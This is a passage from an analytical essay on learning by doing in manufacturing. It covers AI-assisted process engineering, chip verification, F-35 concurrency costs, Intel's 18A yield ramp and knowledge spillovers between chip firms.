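A better start followed by slower learning resembles the head start B in the Stanford Research Institute's formula. If the rate of learning is unchanged, the better start resembles Davidson's shift. If learning is also faster, the result is closer to what Kokotajlo expects from superintelligence.

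Vidal and Schilling used the board game Go to test the effect of preparation. Ten teams of three beginners played an average of 142 games each against a computer, over ten hours spread across two days. Every team received three pages of rules and advice but could decide whether to read them before starting. Afterwards, the players rated how much they had studied and used the instructions.

On the fitted curves, teams that reported more study started with scores about 50% higher but improved more slowly, and their advantage disappeared after about 94 games. One would expect this if the instructions contained only things the other teams would soon learn by playing. The Boeing study of aircraft production came to a similar conclusion about planning and tooling.

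The evidence is weak. The teams chose how much to study, so those that studied more may have differed in other ways, and they reported the amount from memory. Three pages of advice is also very little preparation. Vidal and Schilling mention a 1984 study by Lieberman in which research spending made the learning curve steeper, so preparation evidently doesn't always flatten the curve. The difference may depend on whether people prepare by solving particular problems in advance or by learning methods that help with later ones.

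### Engineers against algorithms

Etching, in which an electrically charged gas called a plasma cuts a pattern into a wafer, is one of the harder steps in making chips. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned the development of an etching process into a game. Most of the team worked at Lam Research, which makes etching machines. Players chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, to try to cut a deep hole of the right shape. They submitted each set of choices, called a recipe, to a simulator instead of a real machine. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch another $1,000, based on actual costs.

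About 0.003% of random recipes met the target, so random guessing would take about 33,000 attempts and cost at least $33 million. The best engineer met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers, with more than seven years of experience, spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

Kanarik and colleagues then tried three algorithms that use the results so far to choose the next recipe. The algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 runs. One run that the researchers allowed to continue past $105,000 eventually cost $739,000.

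The cheapest approach was for the engineer to start and an algorithm to finish, which cost a median of $52,000 with the best algorithm. The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting, and this alone made a random recipe about 90 times more likely to succeed. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little information, while handing over too late raised the cost again because the engineer was no longer choosing recipes well. Engineers nearly always changed just one or two settings at a time. That works while errors are large, but close to the target the settings affect one another and six measurements have to be right at the same time.

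The result is good evidence that knowledge can replace much trial and error, but it does not show how well simulation predicts a real machine. Kanarik and colleagues had fitted the simulator to existing data so that its results broadly resembled those of real experiments. They avoided real wafers partly because differences between wafers, instruments and machines would have made the scores hard to interpret. Engineers in a factory have to learn about those differences.

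The game would have been pointless if companies had a perfect simulator. Each simulation took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, so 250 such computers could try about 35,000 recipes in a day. Even random guessing at that rate would probably cost less than a hundred real wafers. Companies still pay for wafers because their simulators are not accurate enough near the target, where small errors matter most. Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will continue to need new data there.

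### Language models as process engineers

Kanarik and colleagues also expected human expertise to remain essential for the foreseeable future, because engineers had knowledge that the algorithms lacked. Language models have since acquired much of what is in textbooks and manuals. Yanguas-Gil had two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, find how long each gas should flow in simulated deposition processes. The models were not told in advance whether growth would level off. Their average number of trials ranged from 5 to 26 across processes and starting points, and they reported success in every run but one.

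Some of those successes were doubtful. When a slow process started from a poor guess, GPT-5 stopped at 86% of full growth on average. Its answers also varied between runs. This problem was much easier than etching, with only two settings to find and a simple theory linking them to the result.

A more demanding example is lithography, which uses light to project a circuit's pattern onto a wafer. The printed shapes are distorted, so software alters the pattern beforehand to compensate. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *VPEvolve* that the recipes for this software can run to tens of thousands of lines, because engineers add a local rule whenever a simulation or test chip reveals a shape that prints badly. Each new rule can interfere with older ones.

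Li and colleagues gave a language model the software's manuals, tools for analysing layouts, and a set of notes that it revised after every trial. It had ten simulated trials on each of 20 layouts. The average displacement of the worst-placed edge fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on one type of layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on another. An algorithm of the kind Kanarik and colleagues tested reached only 17.9 and 21.8, but it could adjust only general settings, not write local rules. A version of the language-model system that could not revise its notes reached 8.1 and 16.1.

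The comparison with frozen notes suggests that reasoning about past trials increased how much the system learned from each new one, which is k in Davidson's formula. Ten trials were enough for a large improvement. But the trials all used a fixed simulation of the printing process, so the results depend on how closely the simulation matches a real factory. Such simulations still need to be fitted to real samples, though perhaps only a few. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators* (2026), for example, concerns fitting etching simulators to a few microscope images.

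### Chips that work the first time

Chip designers simulate a new chip extensively before anyone makes it, because a mistake can mean paying for a second version. Most chips still have at least one serious mistake. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, found that only 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips reported that the first version was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%, then the lowest in more than twenty years, according to Siemens EDA.

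A small increase in the number of faults could explain the fall. If serious faults occurred at random and independently, the Poisson formula used earlier for yield would also give the share of designs without any. An average of 1.9 faults per design would leave 14.4% of designs free of them, and 3.0 would leave 5%. The averages would be higher if faults were concentrated in certain designs. Engineers may well have removed hundreds of faults from each design beforehand, so a low rate of complete success is compatible with very good foresight.

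The survey had 320 participants who worked on custom chips, and Siemens EDA notes that processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips, were particularly common among their projects. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, cautions that it does not establish what caused the decline.

Logic errors remain a major reason for making a second version, even though the theory of digital logic is exact, because circuits have too many possible states to test. A circuit with 100 bits of memory has about 10^30, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. Engineers can sometimes prove that a circuit has a certain property in every state without testing each one. Better reasoners could probably prove much more, so proof is a promising way for foresight to replace testing.

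But people must first think of the property. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail when hardware, software and power management interact, even though every part passes its tests and proofs. Sometimes nobody had written down the requirement that the chip violated. This resembles the case of the yellow circuit boards, where the missing fact was simple but nobody had asked about it.

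Predictions of a chip's speed and power consumption also depend on past manufacturing. Designers use models of transistors and wiring that a chip factory has fitted to measurements of its own wafers. When the factory introduces a new process, it has to make test wafers before designers can rely on the models. Engineers therefore predict a new chip in great detail by using what the factory has already learned, but this does not require large production volumes. They catch most design faults by simulation and other checks before any chip exists, and can find most of the rest by examining a few early chips.

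### Building the F-35 before testing it

The F-35 fighter shows the risk of relying on predictions too early. The Pentagon began buying the aircraft long before flight tests were complete because it expected computer modelling to leave few changes to make later. POGO, an American watchdog group, calculated that the armed services would have nearly 800 F-35s in service or on order before testing had fully proven the design.

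The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, estimated that retrofitting F-35 fighters would cost $1.7 billion, including nearly $1 billion for the first few batches, according to Aviation Week's *GAO Estimates F-35 Retrofit Costs At $1.7B*. International Business Times, citing a Reuters report on a draft of the audit, attributed most of the cost to the decision to start building the aircraft before testing was further along.

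According to POGO, the F-35s bought between 2007 and 2014 cost $39.4 billion. Retrofits would add only about 4%, although the two figures may not cover the same aircraft. By this narrow measure, the predictions were not terrible. But retrofit costs don't include the effects of delays. In April 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that new F-35s were going straight into storage because engineers had not finished testing a hardware and software upgrade.

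Officials also had trouble predicting how long the testing would take. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017), they expected to need another five months, which the auditors called optimistic because the estimate was based on planned progress instead of the pace of earlier tests. In 2022, GAO reported that problems with a simulator needed for crucial tests had delayed the decision on full-rate production. At the planned rate of purchases, the Pentagon would have bought about a third of all its F-35s before that decision.

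Flight tests were supposed to reveal the F-35's faults, not high-volume production. If a fault costs $1 million per aircraft to repair, the repairs cost $10 million if it is found after ten aircraft are built and $500 million if it is found after 500, but building the extra 490 may not have helped anyone find it. Hughes made the same argument about power stations. The F-35's history also does not imply that modelling is useless. GAO has since recommended that the programme make more use of digital models, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*.

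### Planning how to cut a part

Machining, in which a tool cuts a part out of solid metal, is a direct test of whether AI can plan production. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), Karvonen asked the best models of the time how to make a small brass part that most machinists would consider routine. All of them failed, and most could not even describe the part from its picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt out of four, but its plans still contained serious mistakes. It often proposed clamping the part where a later step had to drill a hole.

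The models also failed to account for how easily the long, thin part would bend or vibrate. Karvonen had learned from other machinists to start with a much thicker bar and cut down to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supports the part. Karvonen attributed the models' failures to a lack of data, because machinists rarely write such things down.

In this case, though, a good designer could have worked out the trick from textbook mechanics. A round bar of length L and diameter d, held at one end and pushed sideways at the other, bends by an amount proportional to

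L³/d⁴

Karvonen's example starts with a bar four times as thick as the finished part. For the same force and length, it bends 1/256 as much, which more than offsets the greater force of a deep cut. Vibration is harder to calculate because it also depends on the stiffness of the particular machine, which a designer would probably have to measure.

Models have since improved a great deal. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, the engineer Andy describes a later test in which he asked models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to plan how to make two parts on a lathe. They sometimes planned the simpler part correctly but never the harder one. All of them identified when a bar was too short to hold safely, the kind of practical problem that earlier models tended to miss.

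*MillBill* (November 2026) goes further by simulating the cutting itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received digital models of 100 parts, wrote its own programs for a milling machine, and got an average of 94.3% of each part's surface to within 0.1 mm of the design. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 83.0%. The MillBill system, in which a smaller language model chooses the tools and ordinary software calculates the tool's path, averaged 97.4%. The same software averaged 97.0% without any language model.

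Most of this success comes from geometry. The shape a tool cuts can be calculated from its size and path, without factory experience. But the simulation leaves out clamping, bending, vibration and tool wear, so it cannot detect the physical mistakes that Karvonen found most revealing. A high average also doesn't mean that 97% of the parts would be usable, since one misplaced hole can ruin a part. The tests show that AI can now do much of the geometric planning, but they don't measure how many trial parts a workshop would still have to cut.

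### Finding the cause of bad units

AI can also help after production starts by diagnosing faults from the factory's data. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that finding the causes of faults is among the leading uses of AI in checking chip designs. For chip factories, *WaferSAGE* (2026) describes a language model, developed using synthetic data, that examines maps of defects on wafers and suggests which machines might be responsible. *SemiFA* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write failure reports using records from the factory's machines and other evidence. Machine records like these rarely appear in academic work on defects, probably because chipmakers keep them secret. Their scarcity limits what an outside designer could learn, even one that reasons very well.

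Sensors can limit performance more than reasoning does. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, a study by the University of Michigan and General Motors, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on data from ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by vibrating them together. Existing software uses four sensor signals to assess whether the welding tool is worn and whether the metal surface is clean. The models had to use this software to answer questions about a batch of welds, such as which weld was made with the most worn tool.

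Three Claude models answered correctly in all 18 attempts, while GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did so in seven. Its mistakes included skipping welds and inventing inputs for the software. None of the models tested was among the strongest available by late 2026, so such errors are probably not a lasting obstacle.

But Ajenifujah and colleagues marked the answers against the software's own judgments, not against the actual state of the welds. They report that the software judged the tool's condition correctly 92% of the time on surfaces missing from its training data. It judged the surface correctly only 57% of the time when the tool's condition was missing from that data, where guessing among the three categories would give 33%. A language model could therefore get every question right and still give the factory bad advice about the surfaces. Better reasoning might extract more from the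 same signals. Otherwise, engineers would need a better sensor or welds made under the new conditions.

### What happened in factories that adopted AI

Most of these tests used simulations or small data sets. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied real factories, using US Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 and business records covering nearly a decade. The surveys defined AI as a machine that learns about its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, for example by checking photographs of products for defects. Most of the AI systems in the study were much weaker than those of 2026.

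Productivity fell at first when plants adopted AI. Plants that used AI more by a typical amount (one standard deviation) were about 1.3% less productive, after adjustment for many other characteristics. A method intended to isolate cause and effect gave a much larger loss, about 44%. McElheran and colleagues think that figure applies to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, not to digitally advanced ones that were ready for it. The size of the loss is therefore very uncertain.

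Surviving plants that had used AI early tended to grow faster later. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Since survivors are likely to be the plants where AI worked best, these results probably overstate the average benefit.

The early losses came partly from changing how the factory worked. Unfinished goods piled up, companies bought more robots, and plants cut jobs. Older plants did worst. About half of their productivity loss could be explained by their giving up structured management practices that had worked well, such as methods for keeping inventories low. A good prediction about one machine may be of little use if installing it disrupts the rest of the factory.

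A superior designer could avoid some of this by planning a new factory around the AI, with no old routines to disturb. In an existing plant, the designer would need to know which routines kept production running smoothly, including ones nobody had recorded.

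## Must the learning happen one step after another?

A manufacturer has to build things to learn what its designers cannot predict. How long this takes depends on how many units it makes and how many build-test-fix cycles must happen one after another, two quantities that Wright's law merges. Opening more production lines lets a company make more units at once, but the cycles must still run in sequence if one fault stays hidden until engineers have fixed another.

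Faults hide one another easily when each step in a process depends on the step before. If a printer puts solder paste in the wrong places on a circuit board, the chips won't sit on it properly, and nobody can tell whether the oven melts the solder well. Nobody can test the circuits until some boards come out of the oven intact.

### Eight hidden faults

Suppose a new production line has eight faults that can only be fixed one after another, and each fix takes a three-month cycle. The engineers will need 24 months to fix them all.

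| Change | Cycles | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 24 |
| Ten times as many units in each cycle | 8 | 24 |
| Instant thought, if thinking used to take a sixth of each cycle | 8 | 20 |
| A designer foresees six of the eight faults | 2 | 6 |

Extra volume doesn't speed up learning in this example. A factory that makes 1,000 units per cycle fixes the last fault after 8,000 units. A factory ten times the size fixes it on the same day, after 80,000 units. On a plot of cost against cumulative production, the larger factory would seem to learn much less from each unit, although its engineers learned the same things at the same time.

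Foresight helps even when it is unreliable. A designer with a 75% chance of foreseeing each fault would have only a 10% chance of foreseeing all eight, so the first run would probably fail. But on average only two faults would remain, and the line would be ready about 18 months sooner.

Real faults seldom hide one another completely. Suppose one fault ruins 99 units in 100, and another ruins one in 20 of the rest. A run of 100 units would leave about one without the first fault, and that unit probably wouldn't have the second. A run of 10,000 would leave about 100, of which about five would have the second fault, so engineers could start work on both. In such cases, larger runs can replace some of the cycles. Testing the steps separately can also replace some. If the company can get correctly printed boards from another factory, its engineers can test the oven while their own printer is still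 broken.

Some cycles happen before the first unit of production, where an experience curve starts. Chaparral Steel, a Texas company, took 27 months to get from a sketch on a paper napkin to its first production run of a new kind of steel beam in March 1991, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Factory as a Learning Laboratory*. The company spent that time on design, developing a mould, modelling, pilot runs and construction.

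### Trying several remedies at once

Engineers can also save time by testing several possible remedies in the same cycle. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) shows when this is worthwhile. Tests are sequential if engineers use the result of one to plan the next, and parallel if they follow a plan fixed in advance. Parallel testing is faster, but engineers run some tests that an earlier result would have made unnecessary.

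In the simplest version of their model, exactly one of several candidates is right, and testing a candidate shows for certain whether it is the one. Each test costs money, and each round of tests causes a delay, which is also costly. Suppose a fault has 12 equally likely remedies, a test costs $10,000, and a round takes three months. If the engineers always test a remedy before adopting it, the averages are as follows.

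| Plan | Tests | Cost | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6.5 | $65,000 | 19.5 |
| Three batches of four | 8 | $80,000 | 6 |
| All at once | 12 | $120,000 | 3 |

Testing everything at once costs an extra $55,000 but saves more than 16 months, which most factories would consider worth the money. Loch and colleagues find that parallel testing is generally better when tests are slow, and sequential testing when they are expensive. Drug companies used to make and test perhaps five to ten compounds in a round, but moved to hundreds or thousands when new methods made each one much cheaper. When tests become very quick, as when carmakers replaced some physical prototypes with computer models, engineers can run them one at a time and learn from every result.

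Loch and colleagues also conclude that unreliable tests make parallel testing less attractive. They had concluded the opposite in their 1999 draft, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

The probabilities in the model represent foresight. Engineers should test the most likely remedies first, and a designer who could narrow the 12 remedies to three would need one round and $30,000. But the model assumes that the right remedy is already on the list. If nobody has thought of it, running more tests in parallel will not find it.

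Parallel testing also becomes impractical when several remedies have to be right together. If each of the eight hidden faults has 12 possible remedies, and the line works only when all eight are correct, testing everything at once means trying 12⁸ combinations, or about 430 million. Loch and colleagues repeat an example from Herbert Simon's 1969 work on design of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations at random has 100¹⁰ to search. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 tries per dial, or about 500 in all.

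If each of a safe's ten dials clicks when it is set correctly, ten thieves can work on the dials at the same time. The click is a measurement partway through the job. A factory gets the same benefit from an instrument that shows whether one step has worked before the product is finished, or from a modular design, in which each part does its own job and engineers can test the parts separately. A chain of hidden faults is like a safe whose second dial clicks only after the first is correct, so extra thieves don't help. A superior designer could therefore save a lot of time by finding ways to test each step independently, even without knowing any of the correct settings in advance.

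### Faults that only volume will reveal

Some faults take a great many units to find, but hardly any cycles. If a fault strikes a share p of units at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in n units is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, so a fault that affects one unit in 100,000 takes about 300,000 units to find. One example may not be enough to explain the cause, and a 95% chance of seeing at least five takes about 915,000 units.

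The factory can make all these units at the same time. Ten production lines will find the fault in about a tenth of the time one line would take, so volume is what limits the engineers in this case.

A designer who already suspects the fault can often provoke it. Suppose a solder joint cracks in one unit in 100,000 during normal use, but in one in 20 after a week of rapid heating and cooling. Testing 59 units this way gives a 95% chance of seeing a crack. Or suppose a lid jams only when it is unusually thick and its slot is unusually narrow, and each of these happens independently in one unit in 300. Both occur together in one unit in 90,000, but a designer who had thought of the combination could sort through a few hundred parts, pick out a thick lid and a narrow slot, and try them together.

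These shortcuts work only for faults that the designer can describe well enough to choose a test. Repeated heating would not expose a fault caused by damp. Engineers can apply many kinds of stress to look for unexpected faults, but then they have to work out which of the resulting failures would happen in normal use, and false alarms become a problem again. In the solder example, foresight cuts the sample needed for the suspected crack from 300,000 units to 59, but an equally rare fault that nobody suspects still requires 300,000.

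### Noise

Engineers also need more units when a process is erratic, because random variation can hide the effect of a change. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) used detailed yield data from five chip plants to estimate how noisy each process was. Bohn then simulated the same controlled experiments for each plant, by repeatedly sampling real data, to estimate how often the results would mislead engineers. Noise was high in all but the best plants.

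The number of wafers an experiment needs grows with the square of the noise. Suppose a change raises the average yield of a wafer by two percentage points. If yields have a standard deviation of two points from wafer to wafer, engineers need about 16 wafers with the change and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards. If the standard deviation is ten points, they need about 390 of each, or about 25 times as many.

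So a plant that makes its process steadier can learn more without raising its output. This may be one reason factories with similar volumes improve at different rates. A superior designer can also help without predicting any particular fault, for example by tracing the variation to its sources.

Larger samples do not remove every kind of noise. Chip factories process wafers in batches, and if a machine drifts between two batches, every wafer in a batch shares the same error. Engineers who change the recipe for one batch and compare it with another may mistake the drift for the effect of the change, however many wafers each batch contains. They can avoid much of the problem by changing the recipe for only half of each batch, which requires careful planning but no extra production.

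### Output or experiments?

Experiments take up machines that could be making products for sale. Terwiesch and Bohn's *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001) models how a factory should divide its capacity between experiments and production. Selling prices are high during ramp-up, so experiments are expensive then. But learning is also worth most early on, because the factory benefits from it for longer. In the model, the factory also chooses how fast to produce, and faster production causes more defects.

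Suppose that a factory processes 1,000 wafers a week and half of its chips work. For ten weeks, the engineers use a tenth of the capacity for experiments, and they raise the yield to 60%. The experiments use 1,000 wafers, which would have yielded 500 wafers' worth of good chips. The factory then gains 100 wafers' worth every week, so it recovers the loss in five weeks. If the product sells for another year, the factory gains about ten times as many good chips as it gave up, but if the product sells for only another month, the factory gains fewer than it gave up.

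A factory that devotes everything to output can therefore accumulate production faster and still learn more slowly. Terwiesch and Bohn also consider managers who wrongly think that learning comes automatically from making more units. These managers would see no reason to give up any wafers for experiments. A better designer who needed only half as many experiments would give up half as much output, and could justify improving products that will not sell for long.

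Changes to the process can also interfere with learning. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) describe learning during ramp-up as closing the gaps between the written recipe and the process the factory actually runs at volume. Companies often want to improve the recipe at the same time, and the paper weighs those improvements against the learning. In the earlier example, if one change in five introduced a new fault, the eight faults would become ten on average and take 30 months to fix instead of 24.

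According to a 2003 draft of the paper, a company can do best by postponing changes if it knows little about the process at first, finds it hard to learn, and faces steeply rising demand for a product with a short life. A better designer who knew more at the start would have less reason to wait.

### Intel's 18A process

Intel's 18A, the process behind its newest laptop chips, had a difficult ramp-up in 2025 and 2026. Intel rarely publishes exact yields, so most of the evidence comes from executives' remarks and outsiders' estimates. When Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025, he was unhappy with the yields and with the progress, which Intel's John Pitzer described as "sort of erratic" in OC3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* that November. Pitzer said that Intel now had a predictable path, and that the industry's average improvement on a new process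 was about 7% a month.

Part of the trouble was that in early 2025 Intel was trying to improve both the performance of its chips and the yield at the same time. TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026) cites an interview in which Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, explained this. Intel later decided to stabilise performance first, and then concentrated on raising yield month by month. This fits Terwiesch and Xu's argument that a company may learn faster if it stops changing the process for a while.

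In January 2026, Tan said in prepared remarks that yields were in line with Intel's plans but "still below where I want them to be" (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). By April they were ahead of the company's internal projections, although 18A was still early in its ramp-up. In May, Tan said yields were improving by 7 to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that the yield reached 70% in November.

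Tan did not specify what the 70% measured, as 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) points out. It could be the share of chips that pass basic electrical tests, or the smaller share that are also fast and efficient enough to sell at the intended price.

The monthly rates are also ambiguous. They cannot mean percentage points for the whole year, because 7 points a month would add 84 points in 12 months. If each month's yield was 7% higher than the last, a yield of 70% in November 2026 implies about 31% a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the 55% that the bank KeyBanc estimated for mid-2025, which appears in Wccftech's *Lip-Bu Evades Getting Booed As Intel's Q2 2025 EPS Stinks, Revenue Surprises* (2025). Four months before Tan gave the 70% figure, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？傳英特爾 18A 良率升、贏多筆設計訂單* (2026) reported 85%, which it also traced to KeyBanc. The bank may have been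 measuring something else, but outside estimates of yield need caution.

Pitzer and Tan described progress per month rather than per doubling of production, as one would expect if the pace depended mainly on how quickly engineers could complete cycles. This doesn't prove that it did, because output also rises from month to month during a ramp-up, and Sahal's algebra applies to a chip factory as much as to an industry.

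Intel's remarks give some idea of how long a cycle can take. Zinsner said in January 2026 that Intel had begun shifting wafers towards server chips in the third quarter of 2025, and that these would not come out of the factory until late in the first quarter of 2026, a delay of about six months or more. If the delay on 18A was similar, engineers who waited for finished chips before making each new change could have completed only about two cycles a year. Yields were improving every month, so Intel's engineers must have started new batches while older ones were still being processed. They probably also measured many wafers partway through. Each attempt to fix a fault that shows up only in finished chips would still take about half a year, so a designer would save the most time by foreseeing those faults.

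Noise seems to have been another obstacle. In July 2026, Shilov's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* covered an analysts' report that Intel had solved a problem with yields varying from one wafer to the next. PCWPlus' *Az Intel végre kijavította chipgyártásának egyik nagy hibáját* names the analysts as BlueFin Research Partners. If they were right, Intel's yields became steadier, which would also have let engineers detect smaller gains from later experiments.

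Intel also faced the choice that Terwiesch and Bohn describe. It could not make enough chips to meet demand in early 2026, so using wafers for experiments meant giving up sales. The experiments and other engineering work appear to have been worth it, since Intel (2026) attributed some of its extra volume in the second quarter to higher yields and to wafers moving through its factories faster.

Intel had cut the cost of 18A by 40% by late October, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. If the cost of processing a wafer had stayed the same, yield would have had to rise by two-thirds, for example from 42% to 70%. Faster processing and higher volume probably contributed too, so yield probably rose by less.

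Intel has not disclosed which faults lowered the yield, so outsiders cannot tell how many a better designer could have predicted. The company had experienced engineers, extensive simulation and a strong financial motive, but in mid-2026 it was still working towards yields that would support strong profit margins, with a target of the end of 2027. Zinsner said it was ahead of schedule.

Intel's next process, 14A, may be easier. In April 2026, Tan said that 14A was ahead of where 18A had been at a similar stage in maturity, yield and performance (Tan and Zinsner). Intel was not yet making 14A chips in volume, so volume production of 14A can't explain the lead. Engineers may have applied what they learned from 18A, and Tan said in January that Intel had simplified the 14A process. 18A also began so badly that it was easy to improve on.

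## Does each producer have to learn afresh?

Intel's engineers could apply lessons from 18A to 14A because they worked for the same company and had its records. A newcomer has to get such lessons from somebody else. If that were easy, someone would still have to make the units that reveal the faults, but each new producer could skip making most of them. How easy it is depends largely on where a factory's knowledge is kept.

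### From one shift to the next

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, examined this question at the car plant where defects fell by more than 80% in eight weeks. Workers were important in finding the faults, but most of the resulting knowledge was not held by the workers themselves. When a later shift started work, it benefited from much of what the first had learned. Levitt and his co-authors consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

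Suppose a door seal leaks because workers tend to fit a clip at the wrong angle, and engineers change the fixture so that the clip goes in only one way. The next person to do the job gets it right without hearing about the leak. The knowledge is now built into the fixture, so anyone who copies the fixture gets it too.

A new shift is the easiest case, though, because it uses the same building and machines, and the people who designed the fixes are still there to explain them.

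### From one site to another

Accounts differ on how well knowledge transfers between chip plants, and Irwin and Klenow (1994) quote both sides in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. IBM engineers wrote in 1982 that a fix that raised yield at one plant spread very quickly to the others. IBM's plants in Burlington and Sindelfingen made the same memory chip and regularly compared their causes of lost yield. Y. Kimura, who studied the Japanese industry, wrote in 1988 that experience transferred only partly between plants, because yields often depended on conditions specific to one plant. Hatch and Mowery likewise found that companies lose some knowledge when they move a new process.

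Both accounts could be right. IBM's engineers could measure how much each type of fault reduced yield at each site, so they could tell which differences mattered. Without such measurements, they would have had to guess whether a fix that worked in Burlington would also work in Sindelfingen.

Intel's "Copy Exactly" method needs less diagnosis. The company equips a new factory with the same machines, settings and procedures as the one that developed the process, and engineers need approval to change them. This carries over settings that work, even if nobody knows why, along with unnecessary details. The new factory may still differ in details nobody thought to copy. A superior designer who understood the process could adapt more of it to the new factory instead of copying it.

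Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other firms, had to move its knowledge much further when it built a plant in Arizona. Many observers expected the plant to struggle because chipmaking depends so much on learning by doing. In September 2024 the economist Pinelopi Goldberg (2024) noted reports that it was on track to meet its 2025 production targets. This gives slight support to the idea that a new plant can copy what older ones have learned, but a plant with poor yields can still meet an output target by processing more wafers. TSMC also owned both the old and new plants, so it had a strong incentive to share what it knew.

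### From one firm to another

Competitors have less reason to help, yet Irwin and Klenow found that they learned a good deal from one another. They studied seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, using each firm's quarterly shipments. Firms kept their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market prices and market shares, on the assumption that more efficient firms win larger shares. They defined a firm's experience as

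E = Q_firm + α·(Q_country − Q_firm) + γ·(Q_world − Q_country)

where each Q is cumulative output. If α and γ were zero, firms would learn only from their own chips. If both were one, a rival's chip would teach a firm as much as its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, with a learning rate of about 20%. A firm therefore learned roughly three times as much from its own chip as from a rival's, and it made little difference whether the rival was in the same country.

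The rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so rivals' combined output added more to a firm's experience than its own output did. Suppose an established firm has made 100 million chips and its rivals 300 million. With α and γ at 0.3, its experience is equivalent to 190 million chips. A newcomer that has made none gets 0.3 × 400 million, or 120 million. This is a large head start, the B in the Stanford Research Institute's formula. At a learning rate of 20%, the newcomer's costs would be only about 16% higher than the established firm's.

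This example probably overstates how much a newcomer would gain. Irwin and Klenow measured what working chipmakers gained from each other, and an outsider without a factory or experienced staff might gain far less. Their more precise estimates also rely on a simplification that they expect to exaggerate the spillovers. The passage of time complicates their results too. When they added a time trend, the average spillover hardly changed, but the learning rate for one-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%.

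They also could not tell how the knowledge travelled. Engineers may have changed jobs or traded favours, or firms may have paid for it through joint ventures. If a firm can get the knowledge only by hiring a rival's engineer, better reading would not supply it.

Experience with one generation of chip helped significantly with the next in only two of the seven generations. Newcomers therefore lose less by having missed the previous generation, but the result also suggests that each new product brought faults that experience with the old one did not reveal.

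Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, update this work with 2004–2019 data on factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They estimate a learning rate of around 22% and find strong spillovers across borders. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they also find that experience with one technology helps a producer with others. For example, TSMC's long record with older chips made it easier to manufacture the newest ones. The two studies cover different kinds of chip, which may explain the disagreement.

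Their data identify the country where a chip was made but not the factory, so they treat each country as a single producer. They also warn that the spillovers may include better machines from suppliers. If a toolmaker improves its lithography machine after watching it fail in Taiwan, a factory in Korea can buy the improved machine without knowing about the failures.

Goldberg and colleagues stress that firms choose to share knowledge and can stop doing so. Chip designers place orders in several countries and carry what they learn from one to another, and firms license technology or invest abroad. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to those of its neighbours, who were US allies and had better access to foreign technology.

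China had money and a strong motive, so its difficulty suggests that published knowledge is not enough for today's engineers. It is weaker evidence about what a superior designer could do, because restrictions on technology can keep out machines as well as know-how. Even a manufacturer that understood a lithography machine perfectly would still have to obtain one.

### Forgetting

Producers also lose what they have learned. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied aircraft production at Lockheed and found that unit cost did not always fall as cumulative production rose. A model in which experience fades fitted the records much better. Some, but not all, of the experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

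A simple version of such a model is

E(next month) = δ·E(this month) + q

where q is the month's output and δ is the share of experience that survives the month. Suppose a factory makes ten airplanes a month and keeps 95% of its experience. Its experience levels off at the equivalent of 200 airplanes, because by then the factory forgets ten airplanes' worth each month and gains ten. Cost stops falling even though production continues. If output drops to five a month, experience drifts down to 100, and at a learning rate of 20% the cost of an airplane rises by 25%. Something like this may have happened at Boeing's B-17 plant when the company cut production.

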